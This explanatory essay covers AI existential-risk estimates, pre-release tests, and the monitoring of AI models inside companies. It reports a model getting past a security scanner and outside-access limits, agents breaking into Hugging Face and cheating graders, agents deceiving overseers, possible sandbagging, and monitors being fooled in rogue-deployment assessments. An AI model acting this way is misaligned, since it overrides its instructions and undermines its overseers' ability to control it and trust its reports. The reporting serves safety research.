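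Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the Institute asked tournament participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it.

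### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The tournament also included questions that would be answered early, partly to find out whose long-range views deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three others about language-model benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

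The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in either group did no better than a rule that predicts no change.

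The Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks therefore doesn't show that their 3% estimate is right, nor does the superforecasters' success in other fields support their estimate of 0.38%.

The results make the superforecasters' figure look out of date. One of the main arguments for low estimates in the tournament was that sufficiently advanced AI might not arrive in time, and progress has been much faster than the superforecasters expected. When they were asked to assume that general AI arrives by 2070, their estimate was about 1%, which is probably a better guide to what they would say now. That is still well below the experts' estimate.

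### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it says has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, the same threshold used in the tournament.

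The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports experts' median estimates of the risk in two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the estimates are 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

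Other recent figures look far more alarming because they cover much smaller events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in damage or the collapse of privacy.

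These figures are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. LEAP experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18). The Delphi study's risks overlap, its definition includes harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, and its figures are means, which a few high answers can raise. But the difference is still large enough that a "10% risk of catastrophe" means little without the definition.

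### Wording, self-selection and missing feedback

The wording of the question greatly affected estimates in a survey of college graduates that the Institute published in 2023. Asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, they gave a median of 5%. When the Institute showed them the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw* (2025) calls this a 750,000-fold difference. Grace and colleagues think the wording would affect AI researchers less, because researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers, but they did not test this by asking for odds.

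A survey's organisers can also misdescribe the answers. Early LEAP respondents predicted how the panel itself would later classify AI progress, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

Estimates depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that used a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the talk, the median audience member put the risk at 40–60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. People who attend a talk about extinction are unlikely to be typical. *Why do Experts Disagree* finds that the AI experts who know least about safety research are also the least concerned. This may be because studying the subject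 makes people worried, or because worried people choose to study it. A survey of safety specialists could therefore overstate the risk, while a survey of the whole field could understate it.

Larger and better samples would not solve the problem of feedback. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days to which they give a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can check an extinction forecast this way, because humanity's survival to 2100 would be consistent with both 3% and 0.38%, and extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described this difficulty before the tournament began, citing slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

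For dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers instead scored participants on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. The top 20% of superforecasters on this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.088% by 2100, and the top 20% of AI experts gave 0.24%. This is weak evidence for the lower figures, because the top group of AI experts had only five people and superforecasters may just know each other's opinions well.

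### Hubinger's estimate and Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, an informal estimate reached far more people than any survey had. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before about 2030, and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

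Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In another part of the reply, quoted by TheWrap, he said, "I think the risk from present models is low." He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He did not say how it would attack people, according to a BBC News report reprinted by Nairobi Law Monthly.

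Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took the exchange as either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. A financial motive seems unlikely for Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) makes the better criticism that Coxon's post, which had more than 150 million views within two days, included no documents, described no warning that managers ignored, and named no project that anyone could stop.

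Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings impossible to validate, but said it was reckless to dismiss people who see unreleased models. Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, said that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. They may know more, but a company founded on worries about AI may also promote people who share those worries.

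Some outsiders agreed with Hubinger's 10% figure. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in the field have discussed the same arguments with each other for years. Hubinger's estimate is the considered opinion of someone close to the work, but he did not publish a calculation behind it. As with every other estimate here, there has been no feedback on its accuracy.

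### From a decade to a single release

Suppose that Hubinger's figure is exactly 10%, that the risk is the same every year, and that companies together release twenty frontier models a year. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving ten years and 200 releases:

$$1 - 0.9^{1/10} \approx 1.05\% \text{ per year}, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{1/200} \approx 0.053\% \text{ per release}$$

That is about 1 in 1,900 for each release. Other estimates convert in the same way:

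| Estimate | Average risk per year | Average risk per release |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022: extinction, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.005% | 1 in 410,000 |
| AI experts in 2022: extinction, 3% by 2100 | 0.04% | 1 in 51,000 |
| Hubinger: extinction, 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Christiano: AI takeover, about 10% in the next year | 10% | 1 in 190 |

Even the smaller risks may be too large to ignore. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,900 chance that a release kills everyone equals about four million expected deaths per release.

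But hardly anyone who gives these estimates thinks the rate of risk is constant. The tournament's AI experts put the extinction risk at 0.02% for the roughly eight years to 2030, or 0.0025% a year. Their answers for 2030 to 2050 imply about 0.054% a year, about twenty times as much. LEAP's experts estimated that the risk of catastrophe by 2030 would be about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. Hubinger thinks present models carry little risk, so most of his 10% must come from later, much stronger ones. Better safety methods could bring the rate down again. Some of the risk may not come from releasing models, because a model could escape control while its developer is still testing it.

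If only ten of the 200 releases were dangerous and they shared the whole 10% risk equally, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 95 and the other 190 would carry none. A developer that cannot tell which kind of model it has should give its next one a 5% chance of being among the ten, which brings the risk back to 1 in 1,900. Evidence that raised that chance to 50% would put the risk at about 1 in 190, while evidence that lowered it to 0.5% would put it at about 1 in 19,000.

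## Tests run before release

Forecasts estimate the average risk across many releases. A developer has to examine its next model to learn whether it is more dangerous than that average. Before outsiders have access, the developer usually starts by testing what the model can do and how it behaves.

### How a capability test works

To test a capability, evaluators choose a threat, such as criminals using a model to break into a company, and a task that stands in for it, such as attacking a simulated network. They then try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation, by switching off its refusals, giving it suitable tools and enough time, and running it several times. They compare the results with a capability threshold in the developer's safety framework.

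A test task may be easier than the real work it stands in for. In a common test of programming skill, a model tries to fix a fault in real software, and the fix is checked automatically. METR's *Notes* report that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes written by recent AI agents.

Poor elicitation causes the opposite error by making a model look weaker than it is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its context, prompts, tools and the other systems it works with. Developers test with the best set-up they can devise in the time available, but users may find a better one months after release.

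Testers also have to decide how many successful runs are enough to count a model as capable of a task. If a model completes an attack in one run out of twelve on average, an attacker who makes twelve attempts has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − (11/12)^12).

### Why developers say they "cannot rule out" a capability

OpenAI placed the models before GPT-6 Astra, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level in cybersecurity. It said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

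Developers use this wording because a capability is much easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One success demonstrates it, but ruling it out takes repeated failures and good reason to think that testers drew out the model's best performance. The strongest models now pass the easy tasks that testers once used to rule out capabilities. Hard tasks take months to build, and even consistent failure on them leaves some doubt. If a model fails all twelve runs of a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level.

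"Cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger for safeguards because it means a developer has to act before anyone has proved the danger. But outsiders can learn little from the phrase about how dangerous the model is. A developer can use it whether they put the chance that their model has crossed a threshold at 5% or 90%, and readers can't tell which unless the developer also gives a probability.

### Help with planning a biological weapon

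Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the company's system card, plans by people who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and plans by people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is large.

Someone with a written plan for a biological weapon would still have to do the laboratory work to make it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't show how much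 the models of December 2026 would help.

Neither trial comes close to measuring existential risk. A novice who made a known pathogen might cause mass deaths, but RAND's work on extinction suggests that only a far deadlier pathogen could end humanity. The worst outcomes would probably require experts to create a new pathogen, and a trial with novices doesn't measure how much a model helps experts.

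### Breaking into a protected company network

The strongest recent evidence about hacking comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI has since built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no weakness planted for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim is to find out whether a model can discover and exploit a route through such a network on its own.

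AISI tested three OpenAI models with their safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

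The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in hacking ability since April. The results also support OpenAI's later judgement that both models meet its Critical threshold. In this case, the earlier "cannot rule out" judgement was an early warning of a real ability.

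The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), the network was smaller than a typical company's, had no internet connection and had no security team on duty. A configuration error also gave the models access to some internal resources that AISI had meant to block, although neither model obtained login details. The lack of defenders probably matters most, because the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took more than fifteen hours, which might have given an alert security team time to notice.

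A separate test showed a similar jump between generations, but more failures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes 226 challenges based on real systems, which the company ran with OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than 60%.

Breaking into one company's network is much easier than controlling a country's infrastructure, and it would be harder still for a model to survive without the people who run that infrastructure. But many scenarios for losing control of AI depend on a model being able to break into networks, because a model that tried to leave its developer's computers might have to get past similar protections. Zero Energy shows that two models can break through such protections when nobody is defending the network. It doesn't show whether they would choose to, because AISI told them to attack.

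### Automating AI research

Tests of AI research ability are running out of hard tasks. When models complete nearly all of a test, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. On METR's original graph, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months, or grew eightfold each year. At that pace, models will fairly soon saturate test suites that are hard today.

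The original suite had few of the long, complex tasks that now matter most. Of its 170 tasks, only seven were complex AI research tasks that take a person at least eight hours, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, while 66 were single steps of 30 seconds or less. Longer tasks cost more to build because someone has to spend days or weeks doing each one to measure how long it takes. METR (2026) notes that most high-quality tests of AI agents' ability to improve training methods either have no human results for comparison or compare models only with people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. It also warns that a model might solve textbook problems well and still be unable to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

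Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR now rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. On another task, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people.

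These results suggest that current models are better at research tasks with a checkable answer than at deciding what is worth researching. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the result. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original, more checkable ones.

An alternative is to measure how much faster researchers work with AI. METR has collected self-reported estimates of about a twofold speedup from one of its own studies and about a fourfold speedup from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Both estimates come with strong warnings, because people judge their own speed poorly and a good experiment would be very hard to run. Cotra (2026) nevertheless argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold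 for research acceleration.

A model's research ability matters to existential risk because faster AI research could lead sooner to a model capable of taking control. The ability does no direct harm, and a model could be an excellent researcher without seeking power.

### Tests of behaviour

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Behavioural tests, which developers often call alignment assessments, measure how it chooses to act. Testers give the model a task and an opportunity to break a rule, for example by exceeding its permissions or hiding a mistake, and count how often it does so.

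OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of its task. The company's evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. But Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers saw Astra exceed its permitted scope, including by attempting attacks on people who maintain widely used software.

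Both findings can be true. A model that breaks the rules in one task out of 10,000 would still do so about a hundred times in a million tasks, even if that is a tenth of its predecessor's rate. If it is also much better at hacking, its rarer failures could do more total damage than its predecessor's.

A more fundamental problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In work for METR, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the surroundings look fake or the task looks like bait.

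A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well for that reason alone. Training might simply have taught it to behave well in such scenes, without any plan to deceive anyone. The METR study shows that models can recognise the tests, but not that they behave differently when they do. Still, this ability makes comparisons between generations harder to trust, because a newer model that misbehaves less may have better aims or may be better at spotting tests. OpenAI's simulation is less open to this doubt than an invented scene, because it uses tasks from ordinary work.

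### Are the settings too artificial?

Critics say that bad behaviour in these tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use. Testers often build a strange situation, give the model a strong goal and leave it only one easy way to achieve it. The model may respond as if the scene were fiction, or act as the testers seem to want. Transformer makes a similar criticism of METR's time-horizon tasks, which test capability rather than bad behaviour.

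The artificiality of a test is a good reason not to treat its rate of misbehaviour as the rate in real use, but a weaker reason to ignore the misbehaviour. Engineers crash cars into walls to study events that are rare on the road, and testers likewise have to create rare situations to see how a model handles them. Strange situations also arise in real use once millions of people give a model work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company, while taking an artificial test. Even a model that misbehaves only when it treats a situation as artificial can do harm if it mistakes a real situation for an artificial one.

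The objection also applies to good results, so a developer who dismisses a failure because the scene was unrealistic can't cite a pass in the same scene as reassurance. More realistic tests would make both passes and failures better evidence about real use, and METR's finding about fake surroundings suggests where to start.

### Cheating among agents

Most assessments test one model at a time, but companies increasingly use many agents together. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, published in November 2026, reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the designs before running the experiments. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheating gave little protection, and agents that had started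 cheating also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Google DeepMind researchers told 100 agents working on mathematics problems not to cheat, but 14% did, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. In one run, the agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. False solutions spread through a shared library, and the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents checked the false proofs, warned others or complained, according to tbreak, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

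How much agents influence each other is harder to tell in real incidents. In the Hugging Face case, many agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been unusually easy to influence. Experiments like Vaid's are better at separating influence from selection because the experimenter can decide what an agent sees.

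Cheating on an assigned task is much less serious than trying to take power. The findings matter here mainly because they expose a gap in ordinary tests. A developer that tested these agents only one at a time would have seen little cheating and badly underestimated how often they cheat in teams. Developers now use large teams of agents for their own research, so behaviour that spreads among agents could affect the development of the next model.

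### What a pass shows

Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its new model is dangerous. It has a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A dangerous model therefore passes 20% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.2}{0.01 \times 0.2 + 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 0.22\%$$

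That is a useful reduction, to between a quarter and a fifth of the original risk. Now suppose that many dangerous models recognise the test and behave well in it, so that it flags only 20% of them. They then pass 80% of the time:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.9} \approx 0.89\%$$

The developer sees the same pass in both cases, but in the second it has learned almost nothing.

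Running more tests helps only if they miss dangerous models for different reasons. Suppose the risk that a model is dangerous is 1% before testing. If three tests each independently caught 80% of dangerous models, passing all three would lower that risk to about 0.01%. But if half of all dangerous models recognised every test and behaved as safe models would, passing any number of tests couldn't lower the risk below about 0.5%. To lower it further, the developer would need a different kind of evidence, such as a way of examining what happens inside the model.

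Even with the better test, a flagged model has only about a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, so there are about twelve false alarms for every correct flag. A developer that explains away flags will be right most of the time, so it may get into the habit and dismiss a correct one.

Nobody knows how often these tests detect a dangerous model. To measure this, a tester would need a set of models known to be dangerous. Researchers can train models to misbehave and see whether a test detects them, but a model that became dangerous by accident might behave differently. A developer that reports that a model passed should therefore give its evidence that a dangerous model would have failed.

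### Google DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

Google DeepMind tried to avoid having to prove good aims. Its 2025 safety case for internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers don't share, because it lacked the necessary abilities. The argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how people are overseeing it, and the stealth of a top human expert. Stealth here is a covert capability, the ability to act against oversight without leaving evidence that the developer would notice.
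2. Tests on stand-in tasks show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming, whatever its aims are.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined this argument using methods from other safety-critical industries. Their six-person team spent about four person-months on the review. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case and explaining its reasoning unusually clearly, but found serious gaps.

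The first premise relies on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that normal oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The reviewers replied that a single change that passes ordinary checks can do great damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and estimated losses in the United Kingdom alone were at least $2 billion. In 2012, an erroneous software change at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of mistaken orders, which cost the firm more than $460 million.

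The CrowdStrike example is better than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show that someone could cause such damage on purpose without anyone noticing the attempt. But they weaken the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth, since getting one bad change past its overseers might be enough. Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems work faster than employees, can all fail in the same way at once, and may produce more than people can check.

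The reviewers also asked how strongly the tests supported the second premise. They judged the results moderately good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. They reached a similar judgement about situational awareness. DeepMind could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed. This weakens the evidence, as in the worked example, because the value of a pass depends on how likely a capable model would be to fail.

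Barrett and colleagues held DeepMind's case to a high standard and began by trying to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They had only limited contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the case in its release decision or had meant it only as research, which would make some of the missing material easier to excuse. Either way, their most important point for later models is that DeepMind's argument depends on Gemini lacking several abilities that the company is working to improve because they make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore wanted the case to specify what observation would make it invalid.

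"Severe harm" also covers events much smaller than an existential catastrophe, so DeepMind's argument was harder to defend than an argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to end human control. But the easier argument would not apply to a stronger successor.

### How well results for one model predict the next

Developers could plan better if they could predict the next model's abilities from the last one's. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single scale. By November 2026, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September. At the usual pace, the best score would have risen by just over two points in those two months.

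The trend has also changed before. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In nostalgebraist's *Shortform*, a commentator separates the index by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The fairly smooth industry trend therefore hides sudden changes at individual companies, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about its own.

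Even an accurate forecast of the index wouldn't show which dangerous tasks the next model could do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so nobody could have extrapolated from its results that GPT-6 Astra would succeed in every completed run.

Another possible predictor is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the results for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

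If the recent fall in loss continues, each new OpenAI model could differ from its predecessor far more than past models did. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation, arguing that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied all the accumulated research at once. If so, much of the fall is a one-time catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the graph comes from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the sample was small. OpenAI's figures also include an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so OpenAI has already taken at least one further step.

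Pretraining loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't measure the effect of the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). That 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

OpenAI's loss figures currently show a sharp break in 2026, but the Epoch index and another index that METR uses do not. METR hypothesises that the measures disagree because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

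Loss is still useful because a developer can measure it early. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer that sees an unusually large fall in loss can tighten its controls and prepare harder tests before reinforcement learning begins, which is when the model first acts on other computers.

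## Monitoring and incidents inside the companies

Besides running tests on a new model, a developer can monitor it by reviewing what it does in training, testing and internal use, either while it works or afterwards. Monitoring provides evidence from real tasks.

### How monitoring works

A large developer runs far more sessions than people could read, so software does most of the reviewing. Security tools watch networks and accounts for unusual activity. In a typical setup, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent also checks another by reading its actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The monitor may block an action, pause the session or alert a person, who decides what to do next. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions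 and unapproved strategies. It also warns that many of the techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

Monitoring can reveal behaviour that tests miss, because a test covers only the situations its designers thought of and usually lasts a few hours. Employees give a model a much wider range of work, some of which runs for days. These tasks are real, so evaluation awareness is a smaller problem, although a model may still work out that people are watching.

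In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model it had built to work alone for very long periods had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using the model under limited, monitored conditions, it did things that the company's tests before deployment had not captured.

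In one task, the model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked it, but it got past the scanner and was explicit about this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

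OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later reported no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

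This is roughly how monitoring should work. Few people had access, the company noticed the problem, and it could stop the model. But OpenAI had designed the new safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay provides little evidence of how well they would catch a different kind of failure. The company also closed the GitHub post too late to keep the results private, since other participants had already used the model's method in their own entries. The disclosure did no real harm, but a leaked password or a copied model would have been just as hard to take back.

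### METR's assessment of four companies

OpenAI chose which of its incidents to describe. METR made a broader assessment, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, between February 16 and March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the companies' internal use of AI as a whole, so METR can repeat the assessment periodically without waiting for a release.

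METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

- **Means.** Where a computer can cheaply check the work, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
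- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's chain of thought, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately.

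METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

Permanent loss of control requires AI systems that people cannot shut down, so this finding is evidence against an existential risk from the models of early 2026. It is stronger evidence than one company's tests of one model, because it covers unreleased models at four companies and accounts for the safeguards around them. But it goes out of date quickly, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months. The advances in hacking that AISI measured later in the year make that more plausible.

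METR disclosed how much it had depended on the companies. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

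These terms probably affected the details more than the main conclusion, since four AI companies are unlikely to have chosen to announce that their agents could plausibly go rogue. But the terms prevent outsiders from learning which company had the weakest monitoring, which they would need to know to judge any one company's next release.

### The attack on Hugging Face

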